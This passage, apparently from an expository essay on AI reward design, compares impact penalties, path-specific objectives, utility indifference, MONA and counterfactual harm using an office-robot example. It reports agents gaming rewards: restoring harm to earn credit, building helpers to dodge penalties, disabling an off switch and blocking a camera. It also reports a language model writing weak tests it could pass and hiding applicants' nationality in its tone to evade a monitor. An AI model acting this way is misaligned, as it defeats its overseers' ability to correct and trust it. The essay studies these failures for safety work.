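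In another grid, the belt carried a vase that would break when it reached the end. The agent had 20 steps and got a reward of 50 for taking the vase off. Under the inaction baseline with discounted relative reachability, agents took the vase off, collected the reward, and put the vase back on the belt to break. The vase is broken in the inaction baseline, so agents were penalized at every step for an intact vase, and keeping it safe after collecting the reward only lowered their score.

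| Baseline | Sushi on the belt | Vase on the belt |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Takes it from the customer | Saves it |
| Inaction | Leaves it alone | Saves it, then puts it back to break |
| Stepwise inaction | Leaves it alone | Saves it |

The table gives the results for one distance measure, discounted relative reachability. With an undiscounted measure that counted only losses, agents had no reason to put the vase back, because taking it off the belt was reversible and brought no penalty. Turner and colleagues also found, in their own version of the vase grid, that agents with an inaction baseline put the vase back. Their full method, with the stepwise baseline, absolute changes and simulated futures, avoided side effects in all five of their grids.

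In the vase experiment, the agent makes the repair, collects the reward and then restores the harm, which is close to manufactured harm in reverse order. An inaction baseline can even strengthen the office robot's original exploit. Suppose the robot has the bonus of 5 and a penalty of 1 for each step that ends with the floor different from the baseline. After it has cleaned a visitor's spill, spilling and cleaning again earns 2 over two steps, while idling on the clean floor for those steps loses 2. The exploit is therefore worth 4 more than idling, compared with 3 before the designer added the penalty.

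A larger penalty doesn't solve the problem. To stop the robot from spilling and cleaning in an office without visitors, the penalty must be above 3 per step. But then, if the robot cleans up a visitor's spill, the penalties for keeping the floor clean add up to more than the bonus, unless it waits until the last step to clean.

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* suggests rewarding the agent for every state in which the vase is intact, instead of once for taking it off the conveyor belt. This is again a state-based reward, and it removes the agent's reason to put the vase back.

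### Counting gains, losses or both

The stepwise baseline prevented the reversal in the vase experiment. Whether it also works for rewarding repair depends on how the designer treats gains and losses. Suppose a clean floor is worth 5 and a dirty one 0, and the designer compares the floor after each action with how it would be if the agent had idled. Spilling then lowers the value from 5 to 0, and cleaning raises it from 0 to 5.

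| What the designer counts | Clean a visitor's spill | Spill, then clean |
|---|---|---|
| Gains as credit and losses as charges | 5 − 1 = 4 | −5 + 5 − 2 = −2 |
| Gains only, as credit | 5 − 1 = 4 | 0 + 5 − 2 = 3 |
| Losses only, as charges | 0 − 1 = −1 | −5 + 0 − 2 = −7 |
| All changes, as charges | −5 − 1 = −6 | −5 − 5 − 2 = −12 |

If only gains count, the robot can again come out 3 ahead by spilling and then cleaning up. If losses count too, the penalty for spilling cancels the credit for cleaning, and the robot is left worse off by the amount of its effort. Relative reachability penalizes losses, while attainable utility preservation penalizes both gains and losses. Both methods discourage spilling, but neither gives the robot a reason to clean.

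The cancellation holds for any sequence of actions if the designer looks far enough ahead. Let J(t) be the score the episode would end with if the robot acted as it actually did up to step t and then idled until the end. The signed credit for step t is J(t) − J(t−1). Over an episode of T steps, these credits add up to

[J(1) − J(0)] + [J(2) − J(1)] + … + [J(T) − J(T−1)] = J(T) − J(0).

J(T) is the score with the robot, and J(0) is the score if it had idled throughout. The total, J(T) − J(0), is therefore the difference reward, with inaction used in place of the robot's absence. The intermediate terms cancel as they do for potentials, but only if losses count in full. If the designer leaves out the negative terms, the robot can collect the positive ones repeatedly.

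### Effects that arrive later

The exploit returns if the comparison looks only one step ahead, even when gains and losses both count. Suppose the robot nudges a cup and it starts to slide. The floor is still clean, so the robot loses only 1 for its effort. In the next step the cup will fall if the robot idles, so the robot gets 5 − 1 = 4 for steadying it. Without ever wetting the floor, the robot has gained 3 in two steps, as much as it did from spilling and cleaning.

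The usual remedy is an inaction rollout, a simulation of what would happen if the agent did nothing from then on. The designer compares a simulation from the state after the action with one from the baseline. The cup falls only in the simulation that follows the nudge, so the robot loses 5 for nudging it and gains 5 for steadying it.

The off-switch grid shows how much the rollout can matter. The agent's penalty for disabling the switch depended on how much longer it would keep running. Compared with a single idle step, the penalty was 1 before scaling, because after idling the agent could still disable the switch a step later. Compared with actual shutdown, the penalty would have been 1/(1 − γ), or 250 at Turner and colleagues' discount of 0.996. Their version without rollouts, which used the single-step comparison, disabled the switch.

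Rollouts require a model of the world, and they miss any effect that occurs after the simulation ends. Lindner and colleagues point out that simulating inaction after every action also misjudges plans with several steps. If a robot jumps, for example, the simulated robot does nothing to prepare for landing.

### Interference and repair

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* formally defines an incentive to interfere. An agent has this incentive if, with the task reward set to zero and only the extra reward or penalty left, it can do better than it would by following the baseline policy, such as doing nothing. The paper proves that in a deterministic world, its own extra reward for keeping future tasks possible creates no such incentive once that reward includes a baseline. In a sushi-grid experiment with neural-network approximations, adding the baseline reduced interference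 from 0.64 to 0.05 times per episode.

By this definition, wiping up a customer's spilled coffee is interference unless cleaning is part of the task. Like taking a customer's sushi, it changes something the robot did not cause. A measure that treats inaction as ideal doesn't distinguish the welcome change from the unwelcome one. The designer has to make that distinction in the task reward, and if that reward is a bonus for repairs, the robot can again earn it by causing harm and then repairing it.

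For the same reason, the penalties can discourage valuable repairs. Armstrong and Levinstein recognized that an AI designed to have a low impact would not deflect an asteroid heading for Earth. In an example from Lindner and colleagues, an AI running a chemical plant discovers how to capture carbon dioxide at no cost, but an impact penalty discourages it from doing so.

Chance also complicates the comparison. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* describes a person who has a 10 percent chance of walking into a room and knocking over a vase. The agent should leave the vase alone if the person knocks it over, and should not break it otherwise. An average over both possibilities can't express this, so the designer has to compare what happens with the agent to what would have happened without it, given the same chance events. The paper leaves open how to do this outside a simulator.

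### Agents that build other agents

An agent can also avoid a penalty by getting something else to act for it. *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* gives an example on a grid where a robot can assemble a second robot from parts. Under the stepwise baseline, the penalty is zero whenever the agent does nothing. The agent can therefore build the second robot and stand still for the rest of the episode, incurring no further penalty whatever the second robot does.

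The agent must also avoid a penalty for building the helper. In the example, the penalty depends on how quickly the agent could reach a red button. The agent programs the helper to stay still for two turns and then act freely. The helper can't get in the agent's way during those turns, so the agent could reach the button as quickly as before and receives no penalty for building the helper.

Under the inaction baseline, a penalty on lost ability still constrains the agent, because an agent that gives its legs to an independent helper can no longer reach the button. A penalty on gained ability fails because it counts only the agent's own power, and the gained power belongs to the helper. More generally, an agent can escape a limit on what it is *able* to do by restricting its own future choices, so that the limit applies only to what it actually does.

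Attainable utility preservation is more vulnerable to this trick than a difference reward is. If the office robot builds a helper that spills coffee, the spills would not have happened without the robot, so they count against it in G. But this only works if the designer traces the spills back to the robot. One commenter on the post thought the underlying problem was a failure to distinguish helpers from people. If a couple's son breaks a vase, the parents' responsibility depends on his age and much else. Another commenter replied that responsibility is a distraction and that simple measures already work in complex environments. The robot example is a careful argument about what an agent could do, and it involves no trained agents.

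### What "doing nothing" means

Krakovna's *Measuring side effects* lists how to define inaction outside toy environments as an open question. A robot that stands still in a corridor may block it. Turning the robot off may lead someone to turn it on again, as Armstrong and Levinstein noted about their own baseline. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving a car on a winding road. The car would crash if the agent did nothing, so an agent judged against that outcome gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car. They suggest following the road as the baseline instead, but admit that such a policy is hard to define without reference to the task.

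In a chaotic environment, even a small action can lead to a very different future. Lindner and colleagues warn that a heavy penalty for such differences may then stop the agent from acting at all, while a light one may fail to prevent real damage. Adjusting the penalty's weight between trials can take the agent straight from one failure to the other.

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) provides the best evidence that the penalties can work beyond tiny grids. The experiments used SafeLife, a game with billions of possible states in which patterns of cells grow and die. The agents had to create or remove certain cells, and the experimenters measured how much they disturbed green cells unrelated to the task. On the most dynamic task, agents penalized using one automatically generated auxiliary goal caused 39 percent of the side effects that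 ordinary agents did and earned 111 percent of the reward. On another task they caused about three quarters of the side effects, and on a third they also earned less reward. With high penalty weights, they stopped moving entirely.

### Language-model agents

Few researchers have applied impact penalties to language models that act through software tools. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) considers impact measures limited to fairly simple environments, because advanced agents work in settings that nobody can fully observe. According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), researchers evaluating language-model agents have mostly looked for harmful effects. In *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), for example, 11 models each attempted 201 tasks and caused collateral damage in 15.2 percent of all runs and 12.8 percent of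 the runs that achieved the goal. For these agents, the most similar method to attainable utility preservation is in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), where Overman and Bayati penalize proposed actions that several evaluators score very differently from a cautious default.

Difference rewards have also spread to language models. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) lists several methods that credit a language model by comparing the result with a counterfactual. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) removes one agent from a team and measures how the joint result changes. It can't do this for the agent that gives the final answer, because there would be no answer to score. *The Trace Is the State* (2026) objects that removing an agent introduces its own shift, because the remaining agent has to respond without the missing message.

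*Same Luck, Different Choice* (2026) uses the same random events in the actual and counterfactual runs, much as the vase example requires. All these methods assign credit for completing tasks. They could also be used for repair if the counterfactual run began before the agent could cause the problem. If it began afterwards, the damage would be present in both runs, and the agent would get full credit for fixing it.

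### The office robot under each rule

The table compares three rules over ten undiscounted steps. The difference reward uses a score of −2 for each dirty step. The stepwise penalty is 2 for each action that leaves the office in a different state than idling would have.

| Situation and choice | Difference reward | Stepwise penalty alone | Stepwise penalty and bonus of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visitor's spill: clean at once | 19 | −3 | 2 |
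| Visitor's spill: leave it | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Own accident: clean up | −3 | −5 | 0 |
| Own accident: leave it | −20 | −2 | −2 |
| Clean floor: spill and clean once | −4 | −6 | −1 |
| Clean floor: idle | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sliding cup: steady it | 19 | −3 | −3 |
| Sliding cup: let it fall, then clean up | 17 | −3 | 2 |

The difference reward meets all four requirements, as the charge on dirt did. The penalty alone stops the robot from making spills, but also from cleaning them. Adding the bonus gives the robot a reason to clean both visitors' spills and its own, while the penalty keeps it from gaining by making spills to clean up. With a bonus of 5, any penalty between 1.5 and 4 works, a much wider range than the bonus had by itself. But the robot still lets the cup fall, because idling never brings a penalty and the fallen cup brings a bonus.

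The difference reward needs the most information. In a simulator, the designer can run the episode again without the robot. In a real office, someone has to estimate how many spills there would have been without the robot. A robot that can influence this estimate can increase its own credit, as some firms have done with carbon credits.

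## Removing the route from causing harm to earning reward

The schemes described so far change what the robot earns for a clean or dirty floor. A designer can also keep the repair bonus and change which consequences count when the robot chooses an action. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt argue for this approach in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. If a reward gives an agent a reason to do harm, they would remove that reason rather than look for a better reward. The office robot would still earn 5 for each spill it cleans up, but that 5 would no longer count in favour of making a spill.

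### Finding the route

The designer first has to find out where the incentive comes from. A causal influence diagram is a graph of what affects what, with the agent's decisions and its rewards marked. Each arrow runs from a cause to an effect, and no chain of arrows leads back to its own beginning. The diagrams are still in use: *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) relies on them to analyse the problem of getting AI systems to report what they know. For the office robot with its original bonus, one chain is

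robot spills → floor is dirty → robot earns the bonus for cleaning.

*Agent Incentives* (2021) defines an instrumental control incentive by comparing the expected return from an agent's best policy with the expected return from the same policy if a single variable, X, took the value it would have had under some different action. If the two returns differ for every best policy, the agent has an instrumental control incentive on X.

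Suppose the floor is clean and the robot has two steps left. Its best policy is to spill and then clean up, for a return of −1 + 4 = 3. If the floor had stayed clean, as it would have if the robot had idled, there would have been nothing to clean, leaving a return of −1. The robot therefore has an instrumental control incentive on the state of the floor.

Reducing the bonus to 1.5 does not remove this incentive, because the robot would still gain if the floor became dirty without any effort on its part. The smaller bonus stopped the robot from making spills only because the effort of spilling outweighs the gain. Letting the sliding cup fall takes no effort, so the robot still let it fall.

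The diagram lets us check for such incentives without arithmetic. *Agent Incentives* proves that a diagram with one decision admits an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through X to a reward. "Admits" means that the incentive exists for some choice of numbers that fits the diagram. If the diagram is right and has no such path, the agent has no instrumental control incentive on X, but a path shows only that the incentive is possible.

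Philosophers might call the same test a test of intention. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) proves that an agent intentionally causes an outcome, in a formal sense of "intentionally", only if there is a path from its decision through that outcome to its utility. Without such a path, an agent may still cause the outcome, but only as a side effect.

### Delicate states and path-specific objectives

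Farquhar, Carey and Everitt designed their method for what they call delicate states, which are hard to specify a reward for and easy to manipulate. A person's political beliefs are an example. Few people would want a company to write down which beliefs its recommender system should encourage, and a system rewarded for changing beliefs could do a lot of damage.

A state can be hard to reward for several reasons. People may have no acceptable ranking of its possible values, or they may not trust the designer to write one down. The agent may be able to tamper with the mechanism that enforces the reward. The law may forbid trying to influence the state, as with market prices. The designer may want to keep roles separate, as when judges apply the law without regard to political consequences.

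The number of undiscovered bugs in a large program is a better example than a floor, because nobody can count the bugs and a programmer can easily add more. A floor hardly qualifies, since anyone can say how they want it to be.

A path-specific objective scores an action by only those effects that travel along permitted routes. Let a be the action under consideration, ā a default action such as idling, and Z the delicate state. The score is

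U(a, with Z as it would have been under ā),

where U is the return. Everything else responds to the action the agent really takes. Because Z in this calculation is the same for every action, no action can score better by changing it. Impact penalties, by contrast, charge the agent for changing Z for whatever reason.

The designer has to estimate how Z would have changed. The most principled way is to simulate a trusted default policy. A simpler way is to use a rule for how Z usually changes, and the simplest is to assume that Z stays as it is now. In every case, the estimate must not depend on the agent's action, or the agent will again have an incentive to cause harm.

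### Two experiments

In the first experiment, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way always gives a reward of 1. The short way gives 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent can only get past if the person is in the river. Pushing the person in earns no reward by itself. The experimenters also calculated what each agent would have scored if pushing had carried a penalty of 11, which the agents never received.

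| Agent | What it does | Average return | Return with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Pushes, then takes the short way | 10 | −1 |
| Path-specific | Takes the long way | 1 | 1 |
| Path-specific, with one action in ten random | Takes the long way, or the short way if it has pushed by accident | 1.43 | 0.9 |

The path-specific agent's score is calculated as if the person will stay where they are now. While the person is on the short way, the agent therefore calculates no gain from pushing them off it. But if a random action has already put the person in the river, the score is calculated with the person there, and the short way is worth 10. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt think a designer would often want this, because the agent adapts to a change it did not seek. The experiment has no action for helping the person out, and the objective would give the agent no reason to use one.

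The authors acknowledge that a designer could simply have penalized pushing in this small example. Their second experiment deals with a state that is harder to score. They used an existing simulation of content recommendation, with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users who clicked on a recommendation became more likely to return, and all users were assumed to grow more interested in whatever they were shown. At regular intervals, copies of the best-scoring recommenders replaced the worst-scoring ones. A recommender could therefore be copied for making its users' tastes more predictable.

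The experimenters removed this advantage by computing the scores used for copying as if the recommender had not influenced users' preferences. In 100 runs, all three ways of estimating the default slowed the drift in preferences by similar amounts, with no meaningful loss of accuracy, and increased training time by less than 15 percent.

None of them stopped the drift. Even a recommender that picked articles at random caused some drift, because the simulated users come to like what they see. Accurate recommenders caused more, since they kept showing each user the same topics. This is good evidence that removing an incentive may leave much of the harm associated with it.

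### Two variables for one spill

Neither experiment involves repair. What follows extends the definition to the office robot, and it is a derivation with no experiment behind it.

The obvious choice, treating the dirty floor as the delicate state and idling as the default, removes the robot's reason to spill but also its reason to clean. After a visitor's spill, the reward is calculated as if the floor stays dirty whatever the robot does, because it would have stayed dirty if the robot had idled, so cleaning scores −1.

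The solution is to use two variables, one for whether a spill has happened and one for whether it is still there. The designer cuts the robot's route to the first and keeps its route to the second:

- robot spills → a spill has happened → bonus (cut)
- robot cleans → the spill is gone → bonus (kept)

If the robot considers spilling on a clean floor, the calculation assumes that no spill occurs, so there is nothing to clean later. Spilling therefore scores −1 and idling scores 0. A visitor's spill happens whether or not the robot idles, so cleaning it up scores 5 − 1 = 4.

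The robot also cleans up after its own accidents. Once it has knocked over a cup, the spill already exists when it next chooses an action, just as the person was already in the river. Cleaning scores 4 again, and nobody has to find out who caused the spill or whether it was deliberate. This works only if the calculation starts from the present at each decision. If the calculation started from the beginning of the shift, the accident would not have happened in the default world, and the robot would earn nothing by cleaning it up.

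The bonuses the robot actually receives have not changed. If it spilled something and cleaned it up, it would still collect 3 in total. An ordinary learning algorithm gives earlier actions credit for later rewards, so it would credit the spill with the bonus and learn the cycle again. The designer therefore has to train the robot on the corrected scores, which are calculated as if the spill had not happened.

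Selection among robots can also undo the correction. A clumsy robot earns more bonuses than a careful one because it has more accidents to clean up. If a company compares its robots by total bonus and copies the best earners, it will end up with clumsy robots. The recommender experiment avoided this problem because the experimenters corrected the scores that determined which systems were copied.

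The cut removes the robot's reason to avoid causing spills as well as its reason to cause them. Suppose a cup stands in the robot's way. Going round it takes an effort of 1, and knocking it over takes none. Since the calculation ignores any spill the robot causes, knocking the cup over scores 0 and going round scores −1. Adding the penalty of 2 per dirty step doesn't help if the designer applies the same cut to it, because the robot would also ignore the penalty for spills it causes.

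For the same reason, the robot doesn't steady the sliding cup. The calculation assumes the same spill whichever action the robot picks, so the bonus no longer gives it a reason to wait for the cup to fall. But steadying the cup still takes an effort of 1 and earns nothing.

### What the designer has to know

Experiments generally cannot measure path-specific effects that unfold over more than one time step. In the office, the designer would need to see the robot tip over a cup, with all the effects on the robot's position and battery, while the coffee stays where it was. This can't happen in a real trial, but it can in a simulator, where the designer can set the variables separately. Without a simulator, the designer has to rely on assumptions or approximations.

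Farquhar, Carey and Everitt also require the delicate state to be stable, meaning that an agent with no interest in the state is unlikely to damage it by accident. They compare a state that is stable but easy to manipulate to a puzzle box, which opens under the right pressure in the right places but survives being used as a mallet. An office where people leave full cups on the edges of desks is not stable, because a robot indifferent to spills would cause many of them just by driving about. Stability is hard to prove, and they point out that several earlier proposals relied on it implicitly.

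The diagram may be wrong. Suppose the robot earns its bonus by closing cleaning requests, which people file when they see a spill. If the designer draws the requests as a separate effect of the robot's behaviour, cutting the route through "a spill has happened" leaves open the route through the requests.

In *Counterfactual control incentives*, Armstrong and Gorman (2021) criticize the method on related grounds. In their example, an algorithm that chooses opponents for new players of a mobile game can match a newcomer with a strong player who has a flashy, expensive sword. The newcomer loses, blames the sword and buys one, although a cheaper sword is just as good. The designer can score the algorithm as if the newcomer's opinion of the swords had not changed. This works if everything else the newcomer learns from the match is independent of that opinion. If the two are correlated, the algorithm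 may be able to exploit what still counts toward its score and behave much as if it were manipulating the opinion.

Researchers who had developed the diagrams replied that a missing incentive never implied a missing influence, and they added the word "instrumental" to the name for clarity. Another commenter suggested that designers should speak of suppressing an incentive instead of removing it, and gave an example in which the cut does help. A site suggests five posts in a row, and users leave the first time they decline to click. They have a 50 percent chance of clicking on each cat post. They have a 40 percent chance of clicking on a first panda post, but doing so changes their taste, and they then click on every further panda post. Five panda posts bring 2 clicks on average, and five cat posts bring about 0.97. If the calculation ignores the change in taste, the estimate for five panda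 posts drops to about 0.66, so the agent shows cats.

An agent can also ignore too much. *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel* describes an agent that disregards its influence on a shutdown button. Chris Olah suggested the approach, a forerunner of path-specific objectives, and Jessica Taylor helped formalize it. One commenter imagined a coin toss that determines whether someone will press the button. The agent sees the coin but acts as if it carried no information, so it makes the same product however the coin lands. Another commenter thought this was the right behaviour, since the coin matters only through the button. The same behaviour would be a fault in a robot that should fetch a mop when it sees an accident coming.

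It can be hard to remove one influence on a model's behavior while keeping another. In *Resist and Update*, Yang and Yeung (2026) tried to make language models ignore social pressure when reporting their beliefs but still respond to evidence. Models trained only to resist pressure also resisted new wordings of it, but they almost stopped responding to evidence, scoring about 0.01 on that measure. Fine-tuning achieved both aims only when the training explicitly covered both. A robot trained only not to benefit from spills might similarly lose its motivation to clean them up.

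### Cancelling the gain

A designer can add or subtract reward so that an event makes no difference to the agent, instead of leaving the event out of the calculation. Stuart Armstrong proposed this idea, called utility indifference, in 2010. Its best-known use is to remove an agent's reason to disable its off switch. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) explains that, under this principle, an agent that is shut down should receive the reward it would have expected to earn if it had kept running.

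Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, give an example closer to manufactured harm. A robot at the door of a concert gives wristbands to people who look old enough to drink, and later serves drinks at the bar. A human checks 1 percent of guests at the door. The robot loses 1 point if it asks for identification or if the human finds that it made a mistake. At the bar, it earns 1 point for each drink it serves to someone with a wristband and loses 1 for serving anyone else. Half the guests are adults, and judging a guest's age by appearance gives the right answer two times out of three.

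The robot earns about 0.50 per guest if it gives wristbands only to people who look old enough, and 0.99 if it gives one to everybody, so it gives everybody a wristband to sell more drinks. Each job has a sensible reward, but the robot uses the first job to get more customers for the second.

Armstrong and O'Rourke add a correction when the robot moves from the door to the bar:

C = V(old reward) − V(new reward),

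where V is the return the agent can expect from that point on. The correction subtracts whatever the robot stands to earn at the bar. Extra wristbands no longer bring any gain, so at the door the robot goes by appearance alone. Once it is at the bar, the correction is in the past and the robot serves everyone who has a wristband.

The designer can use the same correction for the office robot. When a spill appears on a clean floor, the robot can expect to gain 5 − 1 = 4 by cleaning it, so the designer deducts 4 at once. If the robot makes the spill itself and then cleans it, it gets −1 − 4 + 4 = −1. If a visitor makes the spill, the robot also loses 4, but it can't avoid that deduction and still gains 4 by cleaning. An advantage of this correction is that it applies to every spill, so the designer doesn't have to find out who made it.

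The designer has to set the size of the deduction correctly. If the spill appears after the last step in which the robot could clean it, the robot has nothing to gain and the deduction should be 0. If the deduction is too small, the robot still gains reward by making spills. Armstrong and O'Rourke also note that an agent has no reason to protect the correction, because it would not expect to lose anything by deleting it.

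When the compensation is calculated also matters. *Human Control* (2023) shows that, in the off-switch version, the agent acts as if nobody could ever tell it to shut down. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) simulates an agent that exploits this by building a small arm that will press its off switch if it loses a bet. Because the agent plans as if the switch will stay unpressed, it plans as if it cannot lose, and with some versions of the correction it accepts bets at any odds. Calculating the compensation when someone presses the button, instead of one step earlier, avoids this flaw. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* found a different problem with a naive version, in which the agent could still have a reason to avoid situations where someone might press the button.

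### Approving each step

Path-specific objectives and utility indifference both require the designer to identify the event that the agent should not exploit. Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA; Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) is a training method for cases where the designer can't identify that event. The agent learns only from the reward for its current action, so a later bonus never reinforces an earlier action that set it up. Developers who train language models to correct themselves can similarly mask credit so that a good second answer does not reinforce a bad first one.

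A purely short-sighted robot would not cross a room to reach a spill. MONA makes up for this with approval from an overseer, who judges how useful each action is likely to be later. The agent picks the action with the highest

immediate reward + approval.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action leads to later states and rewards, so the agent has an instrumental control incentive on all of them. MONA changes the causal influence diagram by removing later rewards from what the current action maximizes. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the agent then has control incentives only on the immediate state, reward and approval. It may therefore try to mislead the overseer about its current action, but it gains nothing by preparing to exploit a later reward.

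They tested this in three settings, giving both methods the same rewards at each step.

In the first experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A second model checked that the tests were valid and correct, but not that they covered the whole problem. Across ten runs, ordinary training taught the model to write simple tests that poor code could pass. Models trained with MONA had lower measured rewards but did better on separate, high-quality tests. Of the three experiments, this is the closest to manufactured harm, because the model used one step to make reward easier to earn in the next.

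In the second experiment, a model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decided on the loan from the rewritten text. The experimenters built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct answer, while cash flow predicted it 70 percent of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide the nationality in its tone. It described the same income and expenses as a "very low debt-to-income ratio" for a Welsh applicant and as "very little disposable income" for an English one. A monitor looking for mentions of nationality found almost none. With MONA, the model did about as well as is possible without using nationality.

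*MONA three month later*, a follow-up by the same team, reports that the hidden messages also appeared when there was no monitor to evade. The team suspects that the model's earlier safety training had taught it not to mention nationality openly.

The third setting was a small grid with a camera. The agent earned 1 for pushing a box into a hole, and the episode ended when the camera saw a box go in. The agent could score twice by blocking the camera. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) re-examined the original data. In that data, agents with ordinary training exploited the camera in 91.5 percent of episodes and behaved as intended in 7.7 percent. Agents trained with MONA exploited it in 0.0 percent and behaved as intended in 99.9 percent.

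These results depend on the source of the approval. In one variant of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues had a fixed copy of the model finish the task and used the resulting score as approval for the first step. The model again learned to hide nationality in its summaries. Approval has to reflect what the overseer expects, because if it reflects results, the agent can earn it by exploiting how results are scored.

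A mathematical result in the same paper points to the same danger. If approval equals the best return the agent could get after an action, the short-sighted agent does as well as an ordinary agent following the best policy for the same reward. This is reassuring if the reward is right, but with the plain repair bonus, the best return after a spill includes the bonus for cleaning it up. An overseer who predicted bonuses accurately would therefore approve of spilling, so the overseer has to predict what is good for the office instead.

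Heath replaced the perfect overseer with simple classifiers learned from examples. The best of these runs showed no exploitation, but the agent did what the designers intended only 11.9 percent of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, so it may not have learned enough to cheat. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether an imperfect overseer is safe.

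An overseer in the office could approve of each move towards a distant spill. Such rewards for progress made the bicycle agent ride in circles, but a robot trained with MONA would not circle, because that would mean giving up approval now to earn more later. The overseer could also approve of steadying a sliding cup and disapprove of knocking one over.

MONA does not prevent exploits that fit into a single step. In the programming experiment, a model can write code that recognizes each test and returns the expected answer. If one step of the office robot's training covered a whole hour, the robot could spill something and clean it up within that step. Farquhar and colleagues therefore advise keeping each step small enough for the overseer to evaluate accurately. They also acknowledge that an agent may find a longer exploit by chance, and that it will miss good strategies the overseer cannot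 understand. Because of those missed strategies, they did not recommend the method for the systems of 2025.

### How the robot's choices change

The table shows how much the robot gains by making the first choice in each row instead of the second, over ten undiscounted steps. Cutting the route and cancelling the gain give the same results.

| First choice, compared with second | Original bonus | Route cut or gain cancelled | Charge of 2 per dirty step |
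|---|---|---|---|
| Clean a visitor's spill, or leave it | 4 | 4 | 19 |
| Clean up its own accident, or leave it | 4 | 4 | 17 |
| Spill and clean once, or idle | 3 | −1 | −4 |
| Let the sliding cup fall and clean up, or steady it | 5 | 1 | −2 |
| Knock over a cup in its way and clean up, or go round it | 5 | 1 | −2 |

Both methods meet the first three requirements. They keep the full bonus for repair, including repair of the robot's own accidents, and they remove the gain from making spills. They fail the fourth, though less badly than the plain bonus does. The robot lets the cup fall only to save an effort of 1, so any reward above 1 for steadying cups would lead it to steady the cup instead. With the plain bonus, that reward would have to exceed 5.

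MONA can meet all four requirements if the overseer foresees the consequences of each action and wants the right things. It also moves most of the difficulty from the reward to the overseer, who has to judge every step. If nobody can judge every step, a designer who wants the robot to go round the cup has to let the harm from a spill count against the robot.

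## Charging the agent for the harm it causes

A designer can keep the full repair bonus and subtract a charge whenever the robot causes a spill. On this view, the bonus can be as large as the designer likes, provided the robot is charged for any harm it causes. A garage earns money from repairing dents, but it would not profit from denting its customers' cars if it had to pay enough for each dent it made.

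Let h be the charge for each spill the robot causes. The cycle of spilling and cleaning, which earned 3 with the bonus of 5, now earns 3 − h, so the robot loses by it if h is above 3. The robot is not charged for a visitor's spill and still gains 4 by cleaning it. It also gains 4 by cleaning up its own accidental spill, because the charge applies whether or not it cleans.

The charge has to be higher when causing a spill saves effort. Suppose again that a cup stands in the robot's way and going round it takes an effort of 1. Knocking the cup over and cleaning up earns 4 − h, while going round earns −1, so the robot goes round only if h is above 5. Cutting the causal route gave the robot no reason to go round the cup. But charging for harm requires the designer to define what counts as causing a spill.

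### Counterfactual harm

The definition that philosophers use most is comparative. An action harms someone if they would have been better off without it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned this into a formula. Suppose an agent takes action a in circumstances x, and the outcome is y. Let ā be a default action, and let U measure how well off the affected person is. Then

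harm(a, x, y) = Σ P(y* | a, x, y) × max(0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)),

where the sum runs over every outcome y* that the default action might have produced. The designer starts from what actually happened and works out how likely each of these outcomes would have been. An outcome better than the actual one counts by the size of the difference, and a worse one counts as zero. Benefit is the mirror image. Expected benefit minus expected harm always equals the difference in expected utility between the action and the default.

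The paper's main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 percent of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80 percent and kills 20 percent. The default is no treatment.

| | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who survive | 80% | 80% |
| Patients who survive only because of the treatment | 30% | 40% |
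| Patients who die only because of the treatment | 0% | 10% |

The 10 percent are patients whom Treatment 2 kills and who would have recovered by themselves, or half of the 20 percent. An agent that only maximizes survival has no preference between the treatments, though doctors prefer the first. Richens and colleagues therefore replace the utility with

V = U − λ × harm,

where λ is the agent's harm aversion. One unit of harm then needs 1 + λ units of benefit to outweigh it. With λ = 1, Treatment 1 scores 0.8 and Treatment 2 scores 0.7.

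In a model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, fitted to trial data, this weighting favored a somewhat lower dose than the one that brought the greatest average improvement. The lower dose reduced expected harm by 90 percent and average improvement by only 2 percent.

Richens and colleagues also proved that, under mild conditions, no objective based only on circumstances, actions and outcomes can avoid needless harm in every environment. For any such objective, some change in how actions lead to outcomes will make it favour an action even though another does at least as much good with less harm. The penalty for dirty floors is one such objective. The theorem is a serious objection to it only if the designer cares who made the mess, not just whether the floors are dry.

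The formula doesn't specify the default action. If Alice keeps a set of golf clubs that Bob would have liked, she has not harmed him, because nobody expected her to give them away. If she is a shop clerk and Bob has already paid for the clubs, the natural default is to hand them over, and keeping them is a harm. For the office robot, the obvious default is to idle, so it does harm if it spills coffee but not if it leaves a visitor's spill on the floor.

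### When the harm would have happened anyway

A comparison with the default can miss a harm that another cause would have produced anyway, a situation philosophers call preemption. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) discusses a case in which Batman dies of a heart attack a moment before a cannonball hits his body. The cannonball would have killed him, so he would have been no better off without the heart attack, yet the heart attack surely harmed him.

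Preemption could let robots avoid the charge. Suppose two robots share an office and each spills coffee whenever the other doesn't. The floor would have been wet whichever robot held back, so by the simple comparison neither caused harm, and neither is charged.

Beckers and colleagues say that an action harms someone if it meets two conditions.

- The person ends up worse off than a default level of well-being.
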